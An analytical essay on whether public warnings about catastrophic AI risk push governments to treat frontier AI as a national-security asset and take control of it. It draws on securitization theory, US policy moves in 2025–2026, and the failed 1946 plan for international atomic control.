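# Whether warnings about AI danger lead governments to treat AI as a security asset and take control of it

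## The argument and the kinds of state control

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other private companies, most of them American, build the world's most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI. Some of these companies' executives, along with many outside researchers, describe the technology as a possible threat to human survival and ask governments to limit it. Their critics answer that such warnings can backfire. A government that believes a private company is building something as dangerous as a nuclear weapon may go beyond regulating the company, treat the technology as a national security asset, and take control of it, gradually or all at once.

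Two other terms come up constantly in this dispute. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them at it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (the text is reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now, so in federal documents the new term covers even modest software. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* notes that this is likely to cause confusion because researchers reserve the word for something that does not yet exist.

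### How its proponents put it

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency until the spring of 2026 and still co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. In a post of 4 June 2026, he told AI companies that if they compare their product to nuclear weapons and then race to build it, they are inviting nationalization, meaning the transfer of their companies to state ownership or full state control. The next day he responded to Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to give the government half the ownership of AI companies. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reported that Sacks opposed the bill but admitted that it appealed even to conservatives. He blamed this appeal on the heads of the AI companies, who he said had advertised the risks without explaining the benefits. He also said that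 public ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress, and could end in an AI that watches citizens, decides what they see and makes their benefits depend on approved behaviour.

The two posts concern different warnings. One is about the comparison of AI to nuclear weapons, which is a claim about catastrophe. In the other, on 5 June, Sacks singled out the forecasts of mass unemployment that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had begun to take back. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, adds the grievance that AI companies snub the military. In March, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, he told an industry audience that companies which do this and also promise to take everyone's white-collar jobs should expect nationalization. By June, Fortune (2026) reported,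 he thought the supporters of nationalization had the momentum. His argument doesn't depend on anyone believing that AI could kill people. His remarks are therefore decent evidence that people in the industry fear nationalization, but hardly any evidence that talk of catastrophe causes it.

The fullest statement of the catastrophe version is a mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* One of its examples is Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to the public, and to offer it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. The essay argues that a developer who does this has accepted the main premise of state control, which is that some AI capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. Nuclear comparisons have the same effect, and foreign governments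 hear them too. If officials in Beijing already assume that Washington and the AI companies work closely together, they may take an executive's metaphor as a sign of what the American government intends. Each government then has more reason to bring its own companies under closer control.

The essay agrees here with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who rejects any comparison between his chips and atomic bombs. He may be right, but his word is weak evidence because the comparison is bad for Nvidia's exports.

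### The six premises

Call the people who describe AI as a catastrophic danger the warners. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Warners describe frontier AI as a threat to survival.
2. Officials accept that description.
3. Officials read it as a threat to the nation.
4. They respond by taking control of the technology and not by limiting it.
5. Limits on the companies, whether the law imposes them or the companies adopt them, strengthen that response.
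6. State control is worse than private development under civil law, that is, under ordinary rules of contract, liability and regulation that courts can review.

Hardly anyone disputes the first. On 30 November 2026, for instance, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that reliably pursues the goals they intend for it, if it were too far beyond their understanding. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) groups their memo with similar appeals from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft within the same few days.

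The second premise is weaker than it looks, because Sacks, who argues from it, does not accept the warners' description. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him in September calling the fears "a panic" and telling the companies to make their own products safe. If warnings lead to state control, it must be by persuading someone other than Sacks. His post about the Sanders bill suggests that he has voters in mind, with politicians following them. Scholars of securitization, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics, have written a good deal about whose acceptance matters.

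Some people who warn about AI danger help make the third premise true. The Cairo Review essay complains that Amodei combines two claims, that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that the United States and its leading companies must keep a decisive lead over China. An official who hears both together will find it easy to treat the danger as a matter of national defence.

The fourth premise needs the most argument, since the warners are asking for limits. Amodei's proposals of 30 November include compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, and a government power to block training or releases, but not state ownership. For the premise to hold, officials must respond to a request for limits with something else, perhaps because they conclude that only an owner can keep such a dangerous technology safe. The fifth premise adds another motive. If the companies are not allowed to build the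 technology, or refuse to supply it to the military, the state has a reason to build or seize it.

The sixth premise is a value judgement, and people who accept the first four can reject it. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and for that reason wants it out of the hands of "oligarchs". According to Futurism, Altman has said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current course. For readers who share this view, the first five premises are a forecast and contain no objection to the warnings. The argument needs the sixth to reach any conclusion about what the warners ought to do.

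### Three claims about cause

The word "inviting" can be read in three ways. In the strongest sense, warnings cause a takeover that would not otherwise happen. In a weaker sense, they speed up an existing movement toward state control. In the weakest sense, they only give officials a justification for what they would do anyway.

The three claims differ on what would happen without the warnings. If the first is true, the companies would stay private and independent. If the second is true, the state would still take control, but later or less fully. If the third is true, officials would take the same steps at the same time and give another reason. Staying silent about the dangers would therefore prevent a takeover in the first case and delay or limit it in the second. In the third, it would achieve almost nothing and leave the public unwarned.

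Sacks's language about invitations suggests the first claim, yet his remark about a fusion already in progress fits the second better. So does most of the Cairo Review essay. It lists four developments that could push Washington toward running AI development jointly with the companies, or beyond that to nationalization:

- a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold of danger;
- a training run or jump in capability that officials learn of too late;
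- military dependence on frontier models;
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

Warnings clearly play a part only in the danger threshold. According to the essay, that threshold would carry more weight if the developer admitted that general release was unsafe. The other developments could all happen even if every AI executive kept quiet about the dangers.

A historical argument supports the third claim. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central control in the name of safety, security, jobs or the sharing of wealth. Thierer opposes such control, but if these reasons are interchangeable, removing one would still leave the others as grounds for it.

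There is also good, more direct evidence that the administration buys into companies without being prompted by warnings of danger. Ma relates that on the day of Sacks's second post, Trump told reporters that the American public might become a partner in the AI companies. His reason was not danger but that people would share in the profits and so come to like the technology better. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a Cato Institute count of 41 companies in which the government has acquired holdings during Trump's second term. They include Intel and a maker of magnets, a product that had prompted no warnings of catastrophe. These purchases are much weaker evidence about orders that restrict who may use a model, because an official who issues such an order usually has to point to a danger. The third claim may therefore be right about some forms of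 state control and wrong about others.

### Degrees of control

Testing rules are among the mildest forms of state control. In the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told federal agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. They can also decline, since the order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing. However, the Cairo Review essay cites reports that several AI executives now think the government expects early access from them, and if developers feel unable to refuse, the scheme is close to compulsory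 in practice.

Procurement gives the state a customer's leverage. Anthropic had brought its Claude models into classified government settings on the condition that they not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Department of War reportedly objected to these restrictions. A supplier can refuse such a customer, but the military will accept a refusal less readily once it depends on the product.

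The state can become a part-owner of a company by taking an equity stake. The US government took 9.9% of Intel in August 2025, as Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* recounts, and reports in July 2026 described Sam Altman discussing a 5% government stake in OpenAI. The benefit to the state depends on the stake's terms, and a small stake without voting rights provides little beyond dividends.

Export licences let officials decide who a company may sell to, and sometimes on what terms. Mint reports that under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department approves certain sales of AI chips to China case by case and requires the seller to give the government part of the proceeds, by one estimate 15 to 20%.

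Compulsory orders go further, because the company has no say. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) also describes a bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would make such interventions a standing power by letting the secretary of homeland security order companies to throttle, suspend or shut down AI products.

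A centralized project would gather a country's main AI researchers and computing power in one state-led programme, much as the Manhattan Project gathered physicists during the Second World War. The nearest American example is the Genesis Mission of November 2025. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the Department of Energy is to combine the national laboratories, their supercomputers and federal scientific data in a single research system. The aim is to use AI in science, while companies continue to build the frontier models.

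Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* offers the Tennessee Valley Authority as a model for full state ownership. The federal government began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals during the First World War. Congress later rejected Henry Ford's bid for them, and the Authority then extended public control of power in the region. Advocates of public AI like this precedent, but at Muscle Shoals the state kept something it had built. Taking over OpenAI or Anthropic would mean acquiring companies that private investors have funded, which would bring disputes over compensation.

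### What counts as a takeover

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, defines nationalization very broadly, counting equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls and the allocation of computing power, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. So broad a definition makes the critics' prediction come true almost whatever happens. It includes India's public funding of domestic AI companies, which Kalash attributes to a desire for home-grown capacity rather than fear of catastrophe.

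Legal ownership is too narrow a test of state control. According to the Cairo Review essay, Beijing steers its AI companies through model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power, mostly without owning them. A better test is who has the final say over what a company trains, who may use the resulting model, and when it is released.

On that test, a reasonable person would call full ownership a takeover, and would say the same of a centralized project that absorbed the companies' staff and machines. Sanders's half share probably qualifies, since he wants it to let the government block harmful decisions and push for better ones. Testing rules, ordinary contracts, export licences and small passive stakes do not qualify. Compulsory orders are harder to classify. A single order about one model leaves the company in charge of everything else. Whether a standing power to issue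 orders counts as a takeover depends largely on whether officials can direct what companies do or only forbid things. A power only to forbid probably would not count, since drug regulators keep medicines off the market every year and few people would describe the pharmaceutical industry as nationalized.

Sacks would not accept that line. In November he predicted a federal department of AI that must approve every frontier model. He said its reviewers would send back "notes" and that approval would eventually depend on what a model tells people about disputed subjects. He has a point, because an official who can refuse a release and set the terms for lifting the refusal is close to directing the company. How much control the official gains depends on which grounds for refusal the law allows and whether a court can review them. Before the November elections, senators from both parties were negotiating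 a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. Under the bill, companies could challenge a block in federal court, according to Freedom Bunker.

Milder measures can also add up to considerable state control. A company might submit its models to the NSA, depend on Pentagon contracts, have the Treasury as a shareholder and need a licence for foreign sales. It would keep its name and its private investors, but officials would make many of its important decisions. Writers on the subject call this soft nationalization, and the Cairo Review essay describes it as already under way in the United States. The essay predicts that Washington will first seek information about the models, then a say over who may use them, then classified development alongside the companies. Outright nationalization would come only if these steps fell short, or after a crisis. If control arrives this way, officials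 will give a separate reason for each step, which will make it hard to show how much of that control resulted from the warnings.

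## How an issue becomes a matter of security

Anyone who claims that warnings lead to state control must explain how talk about a danger turns into power to act on it. The best-known explanation is securitization theory, which scholars now called the Copenhagen School began to develop in the late 1980s. At that time, many security scholars wanted to extend their subject from armies to the environment, welfare and migration. They assumed that threats exist regardless of what anyone says about them, and that more security is always better. The Danish scholar Ole Wæver questioned both assumptions in his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*.

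Wæver treats the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, such as making a bet or a promise. When representatives of the state call a development a security problem, they claim a special right to use whatever means will stop it. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, traces the idea to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who held that such utterances succeed or fail rather than being true or false. A bet fails if nobody takes it up. The theory therefore can't settle whether AI is dangerous. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still think that calling it a security problem will make matters worse.

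### The steps

Three years later Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a general framework in *Security* (1998). According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they kept the traditional link between security and survival but applied it to five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal and political. E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* quotes their definition, in which a speaker presents an issue as an existential threat to something and so wins support for emergency measures that the usual rules would forbid.

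The theory calls this speaker the securitizing actor. In the 1995 essay the actor is nearly always an official, because Wæver says that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one. He adds that people in power can use such a declaration to gain control of an issue. AI executives such as Altman and Amodei don't fit this description well, because they hold no public office and ask for limits on their own companies. For their warnings to produce state control, an official has to adopt the claim and repeat it on behalf of the state. The critics' argument therefore depends on whether the executives' warnings lead officials to do this.

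The actor's claim must concern survival. Wæver's test is whether the threat could overturn the political order and so "alter the premises for all other questions", which is why a security problem takes priority over everything else. He takes this logic from war, in which a state that loses may no longer be able to decide anything for itself. Serious harm is not enough, so the forecasts of mass unemployment that Sacks blamed for the appeal of Sanders's bill would qualify only if someone also claimed that the job losses would bring down the political system.

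The referent object is the thing under threat. Wæver wrote in 1995 that the concept of security refers to the state, and that phrases such as "global security" had no tradition of thought or practice behind them. He also allowed for societies, whose identity can be threatened as a state's sovereignty can. He and Buzan later used the term "macrosecuritization" for cases where the referent object is larger than a state, such as one of the Cold War blocs or humanity as a whole. His original point still supports the critics' third premise, because the officials who receive a warning about a threat to humanity mostly work in institutions that exist to protect a nation.

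A claim of this kind is a securitizing move, and it succeeds only if an audience accepts it. The theory doesn't clearly define that audience. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* quotes Thierry Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka, who complain that scholars will struggle to choose between rival explanations until they specify the audience. With AI, the audience depends on the measure. A president can sign an order after a few advisers have persuaded him, while Sanders's half share would need a majority in Congress and probably a good deal of public support. Saying that "officials" accept the warnings therefore combines claims about several audiences.

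The last step is an extraordinary measure, such as secrecy, seizure or an order issued without ordinary process. A strict licensing law would not count if a legislature passed it in the normal way and courts could review each decision. However, securitization can succeed before anybody has used a new power. Under a 2003 definition by Buzan and Wæver, which Stritzel quotes, it is enough that people come to share an understanding of the threat that makes a call for exceptional measures possible. This definition is reasonable, but it makes success hard to observe, because a change in what people would tolerate leaves fewer traces than an order does.

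### What helps a claim succeed

The 1998 book gives three conditions that make success more likely. The first is that the speaker follows the "grammar of security" by saying that survival is at stake, that the matter takes priority over others and that time is short. The second is that the speaker has authority with the audience. The third concerns the features of the threat, and Wæver later explained it as a resemblance to things that people already regard as threatening.

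Warnings of extinction easily follow the grammar of a security claim. The warners' authority is more doubtful. The executives know the technology better than almost anyone, but they also sell it, and Sacks's talk of "a panic" shows that someone with influence over the president can dismiss them. The nuclear comparison works through resemblance, since few people find software frightening in itself and the comparison links it to a weapon they have feared for eighty years. If the critics have a good objection to the warners' choice of words, it is to this comparison, because a warner could drop it and still say plainly that AI might kill people.

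Wæver had a similar worry about calling environmental problems threats to security. By the early 1990s activists and officials were using the label for pollution and climate change because it attracts attention and money. Of the objections Wæver cites, Richard Moss's is very close to the present argument about AI. Moss held that the label makes people expect the state to provide the defence, and so favours centralized responses by powerful and autonomous agencies. Such responses suit an invasion but not most environmental problems, and Moss feared that they might even bring in the military. Buzan preferred making producers and consumers pay for the damage they cause to giving the state emergency powers by analogy with war. The nearest equivalent in AI policy would be civil liability.

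These warnings were about what might happen, and the essay gives no environmental case in which it did. AI may also fit the security label better than pollution does. Wæver notes that environmental harm is mostly unintentional, while the field of security developed around contests of will between states. A government that fears a rival's use of AI faces an opponent with intentions. Those who warn about AI mainly fear that it will pursue its own goals, which also involves something like an opposing will, though not a foreign state's.

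### Returning an issue to normal politics

Desecuritization is the opposite process, in which people stop treating an issue as an emergency and return it to ordinary politics. Wæver generally thought this better than seeking more security, and his main example is Europe during the Cold War. The communist governments of Eastern Europe feared challenges from their own citizens, so they treated much ordinary contact with the West as a danger to their survival. Under Willy Brandt's policy of détente, West Germany accepted the existing borders and governments for the time being. The idea was that regimes that felt safer would have fewer excuses for repression, which would make change possible.

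According to Wæver, the communist regimes of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their elites had lost faith in their own right to rule, so when the crisis came nobody would perform the speech act of calling for order. He credits détente with softening the regimes beforehand but doesn't claim that it produced the revolutions. His reading is plausible, though a single historical case can't show how much each cause contributed.

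The dissidents and diplomats of that period tried to limit their demands enough to avoid provoking a crackdown. Sacks's advice to AI companies is similar, except that he wants silence about a danger, while they wanted quiet progress toward reform. Détente also suggests that people can talk openly about a problem without making it a security issue. For AI, that would mean describing the risk as a matter for inspectors, insurers and courts.

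### Words or circumstances

Scholars have argued for decades about what turns an issue into a matter of security. *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (Vuori, 2025) describes a split between "philosophical" and "sociological" interpretations of this process. In the philosophical interpretation, which goes back to Wæver's early work, the speech act itself makes something a security issue. It can break with the existing situation and even create the speaker's authority. In the sociological interpretation, words have force only because of who says them, to whom, and when.

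Stritzel belongs to the sociological side. He points out that the 1998 book describes securitization on a single page as both a process of building a shared understanding and the utterance itself, and he argues that these are different theories. He also asks how an audience can decide anything when the speaker is a dictator, an awkward question for anyone applying the theory to China. His own framework consists of the text of the threat, the existing discourse around it, and the power that comes with people's positions. Balzacq had similarly argued in 2005 that speakers use security language strategically, and that it persuades only when it suits the audience's concerns and the circumstances. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, adds that the original theory focuses too narrowly on powerful speakers and the moment they intervene.

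Stritzel's example is organized crime in the United States. He writes that from the early 1950s to the late 1960s, it gradually came to be treated in political debate as a threat to the whole country. No single speech turned the Mafia into a security problem. The Federal Bureau of Narcotics contributed much to the change by working in the background to influence what information reached the public. It could draw on existing images, including rumours about Italian immigrants, the legend of Al Capone, and Hollywood's gangsters with their suits and machine guns.

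The two sides predict different things about AI. If the speech act decides whether AI becomes a security issue, little would change until an official with standing called AI a matter of national survival, and a great deal might change soon afterwards, even in a calm year. If circumstances decide, the same warning could fail in one year and succeed in another, depending on the rivalry with China, the military's need for the technology and who is in office. Altman and Amodei warned of extinction in May 2023, but the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models came three years later. The warnings stayed much the same over that time while the models and the politics changed, which fits Stritzel and Balzacq's view about circumstances better.

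People who warn about AI may still bear some responsibility, because Stritzel's account of the Mafia suggests that talk can build up a stock of images for years before anyone with power uses it. But his approach also has a weakness, because a historian who knows the outcome can nearly always find something in the context to explain it.

The dispute also affects who is to blame. Vuori gives context a larger role but still defends the speech-act side, partly because it keeps people responsible for speaking the language of security. If he is right, an official who uses an executive's warning to justify a seizure is responsible for that choice, and the executive is responsible only for the warning. Sacks's word "inviting" does not distinguish between these responsibilities.

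### Two hard cases

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, together with hundreds of researchers. The statement names a threat to survival and implies that humanity is the referent object, but it proposes no exceptional measure and doesn't specify who should act. By the strict definition it is an incomplete securitizing move, although the comparison with nuclear war suggests what a complete one would look like.

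In the following months, the U.S. government came closest to an extraordinary measure with part of President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report their largest training runs to the government. The legal basis was unusual, but developers only had to report, and no company lost control of its models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. A government that had accepted AI as a threat to survival would hardly have dropped the measure so easily. The statement gained wide attention and probably helped put AI on governments' agendas, but it did not securitize AI in the United States.

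In the second case, officials used the language of security. Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, to test advanced models for dangers. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute, with an emphasis on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and a team on criminal misuse shared with the Home Office. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose new tasks included testing models for risks to national security. Neither body gained the power to compel companies to act, and both continued to test models by agreement with the developers.

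The word "security" alone is a poor sign of securitization. Wæver separates its everyday sense from the special claim that officials make when they invoke it. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, used the language of security to promise lighter rules, complaining that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

The renaming still shifted attention from what AI might do to humanity toward what criminals and hostile states might do with it, as we would expect from the critics' third premise. The warners contributed to this indirectly. Their alarm in 2023 helped create the institutes, and officials who cared less about extinction later gave the institutes a different purpose. Stritzel notes that scholars of risk find much security work happening below the level of emergency, and some writers on AI policy treat securitization as a matter of degree. On their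 view the renaming was a small step toward securitization, though on the strict definition it was not a step at all.

### Two studies of AI

Guo and Zhang looked for such differences in official language on a larger scale. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, collected policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, among them the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order. They wanted to know whether governments that all speak of AI "safety" mean the same thing by it. A program moved a window of 15 words through each set of texts and recorded which terms appeared together. It then scored each pair by how far its meetings exceeded chance:

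score(x, y) = log[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 if two terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always appear together. Guo and Zhang used the resulting network to find which terms had the most connections and which had strong links to other well-connected terms.

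| Texts | Term with the most connections | Terms best linked to other central terms | Closest companions of "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | high risk | conformity assessment, notified body | health (0.52), security (0.32) |
| US | risk | education, employment, finance | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) |
| China | *anquan* (safety or security) | generated content, labelling | stability (0.24), testing (0.23) |

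They conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. In their view, these governments use one name for different things, which will make cooperation hard even for those that want it.

The American result is weak because it rests on few uses of the key terms. The published counts give only 26 uses of "safety" and six of "finance" in the US texts, and "robustness" appears in just 15 windows, the number a single use would produce. The EU and Chinese findings rest on many more uses. The Chinese finding matters most for the argument about warnings because *anquan* means both safety and security, so officials in Beijing may read a foreign warning about safety in a word that already covers national security.

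Guo and Zhang assume, without testing it, that all three governments have securitized AI. Their results give some reason to doubt this, because certificates, technical documents and filings with a regulator are ordinary administration, even if China's requirements reach deep into a company's work. Until 2025, the documents mostly show governments responding to talk of danger with rules. The study doesn't cover the American orders of 2026, and official texts may differ from what agencies do.

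Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, tries to predict where securitization will succeed. He divides AGI into a "low" kind, which companies sell to the public, and a "high" kind, which states build for military and intelligence work. His argument relies on a finding from psychology that people think concretely about what is close to them and abstractly about what is distant. Engineers and customers know from daily use what commercial models can and can't do, so they will resist talk of a threat to civilization. Almost nobody has seen a rival state's secret systems, so claims about them meet little resistance.

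Commercial AI can become the "high" kind, and Max gives three conditions that make this more likely. Its abilities may begin to promise a decisive military advantage. Security agencies may classify the work, which creates the distance that makes a threat easy to believe in. Rivalry between great powers may make audiences more willing to accept claims of a threat. He regards the October 2022 US export controls on advanced chips as a case where officials succeeded in turning commercial trade into a security matter.

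Max's point about classification is a good one. If he is right, early steps toward secrecy make later ones easier, whatever the warners say. The rest of his argument is less convincing. The paper contains no data of its own, and many of the people who signed the 2023 statement knew commercial models as well as anyone. Familiarity made them more alarmed, or at least did not calm them. Max also expects cooperation on commercial AI to survive strategic conflict, as EU-Russia energy trade did after 2014. But Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 broke up most of that trade, which suggests that a bad enough conflict does spread to trade.

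### Four questions for judging an event

The theory does not say how to tell whether a particular warning caused a particular measure. For that, one has to ask four questions about each event:

1. Who had warned, and of what?
2. What reason did officials give?
3. What measure followed?
4. Would it probably have happened without the warning?

The first two questions belong together. If executives warned of extinction and officials then spoke of Chinese competition, the warning may have had no influence, or officials may have restated it in terms that suited them. The reason officials give is evidence of their motive, but they may choose it because it sounds good or because a statute requires it. It is stronger evidence if it also appears in documents they did not write for the public. The question about the measure distinguishes setting rules from taking control, and a change of name from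 a change of power.

The fourth question is the hardest because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings, but comparisons help. If a government does the same thing to an industry that nobody calls dangerous, as the Trump administration did when it bought a stake in a magnet maker, the warnings probably weren't needed. If officials had planned a measure before the warning came, the warning can at most have helped them justify it or act sooner. A measure that closely follows a warning, uses its terms and has no parallel in other industries supports the critics much better.

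The renaming of the British institute shows that a government can act on a different threat from the one people warned about. Researchers and executives had warned of extinction, but the government spoke of criminals and hostile states when it renamed the institute and narrowed its focus. The institute would probably not exist without the warnings of 2023, but the turn toward security may not have depended on them, since ministers could worry about cyberattacks and weapons without believing that AI might end humanity.

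## A threat to the nation or a threat to humanity

The 2023 statement on extinction mentions no country, and neither do most other warnings about AI. They describe a technology that could kill people everywhere or take power from them. An official who took such a warning literally might propose a treaty or a worldwide halt as readily as a national programme. To support their third premise, the critics therefore need to explain why a government would see a threat to everyone as a threat to its own country.

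### Claims larger than a state

Buzan and Wæver (2009) offer part of the explanation in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*. They recall that their theory had concentrated on states and similar groups. Such groups easily come to see each other as threats, whereas a speaker who appeals on behalf of the whole world struggles to find anyone who can accept the appeal and act on it. Buzan and Wæver ask whether claims on that larger scale, or macrosecuritization, nevertheless matter more than they had assumed. During the Cold War, for instance, each camp described the other as a danger to a whole way of life, and governments then treated many local conflicts as parts of that struggle.

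Vuori explains in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* that Buzan and Wæver sort these claims by what makes them universal. Some rest on an ideology that everyone could supposedly adopt, such as Marxism. Others assert the superior rights of one group, as Nazism did. A third kind defends the existing international order, and a fourth concerns physical threats to humanity or the planet, such as nuclear war. Warnings of extinction from AI clearly belong to the fourth kind. The claim that democracies must build superintelligence before China does is closer to the ideological kind, even when the speaker adds that everyone would benefit. Both sound universal, but only a warning about a physical threat describes a danger that the rival government shares.

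Vuori also points to a difference in law, which is probably the best argument for the third premise. In most legal systems, an official who declares a national emergency gains powers at once, whereas an international declaration of a climate emergency does not automatically give anyone new powers. An American official who believed that AI might end humanity could use the Defense Production Act, export controls and the rules on secrecy, but would have to describe the danger as a national one. Congress and past presidents created these laws and rules mainly for national defence and foreign policy, and no comparable law exists for defending humanity.

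Other governments have their own reasons to interpret a warning about humanity as serving one nation's interests. According to Vuori, talk of global security often obscures who is speaking and so gives moral weight to narrower interests, and a state that uses it is bidding for a leading position. China does this too, with Xi Jinping's phrase "community of a shared future for humankind". Officials in Beijing who use the language of humanity this way will naturally ask who gains when Americans use it about AI.

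### Why great powers fail to act

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, wrote his doctoral thesis on why states so often fail to protect humanity from dangers of its own making. An obituary, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reprints his summary. He argues that the great powers decide together whether anyone acts, since no world government can speak for humanity. Two descriptions of the danger compete for their attention. "Humanity securitization" presents it as a threat to everyone that requires restraint by all, while "national securitization" presents another state as the threat and greater strength than that state as the remedy.

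Sears defines macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue describes it as a threat to humanity's existence and offers a way to survive through extraordinary action, but states do not do enough to reduce or remove the danger. Under this definition, macrosecuritization can fail even when states agree that the danger is real.

He looked at ten issues: control of atomic energy, nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the proposed ban on nuclear weapons, the climate emergency, the loss of biodiversity, and AI. He studied three of them in detail, namely atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the treaty against biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onward. His method was to find out which description of the danger prevailed among the great powers and to explain the result by three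 influences:

- how stable the distribution of power between states was;
- which domestic groups had the government's ear, and what they wanted;
- what political leaders themselves believed about the threat.

He concludes that efforts to protect humanity fail when these influences favour describing the danger as a threat to the nation and fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the danger itself.

Sears defended the thesis in October 2022 (Lecavalier 2023), a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and seven months before the heads of the AI companies signed the statement on extinction. By that October, a commission set up by Congress had already told the United States to prepare for a contest with China over AI, and the Commerce Department had restricted exports of advanced chips. Governments therefore saw AI in terms of national security before its makers began warning loudly. Some researchers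 had been warning since about 2014, so the timing doesn't rule out their influence, but it is evidence against giving the executives' later warnings much of the credit or blame.

### The plan of 1946

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb said in 1945 that its principles would not stay secret, that there was no defence against it, and that only international control could prevent an arms race. Governments quickly took up the idea. The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission in November 1945, the Soviet Union agreed in December, and the General Assembly created the commission in its first resolution in January 1946.

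Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, led the committee that prepared a plan for international control of atomic energy. Its panel of advisers worked under David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the technical reasoning. The panel proposed an international authority that would own or control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants, leaving nations only the safer work. A government that wanted a bomb would then have to seize a plant first, which would warn everyone else. The panel thought that a ban policed by inspectors would fail because the same materials and plants could serve power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have to judge the intentions of governments that had good reason to deceive them.

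President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. He wanted punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the control system was working. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) uses the line as an epigraph.

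Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy every existing one within three months, then work out enforcement. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto or to let an international body own its mines and factories. In July the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. In August Truman signed a law that stopped the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan at the end of the year, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan stalled in the Security Council. The talks were still deadlocked in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

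The outcome fits Sears's finding. It also suggests that the wording of a warning may matter little, because Baruch could hardly have put the threat to humanity more plainly. The talks broke down over who would have to trust the other side first. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, before anyone had a plan to offer him. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations that builds on Sears, faults both sides. Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb called for extraordinary measures, according to the author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. Baruch's terms made it easier for the Soviets to refuse, but Stalin probably wouldn't have accepted the milder original plan either.

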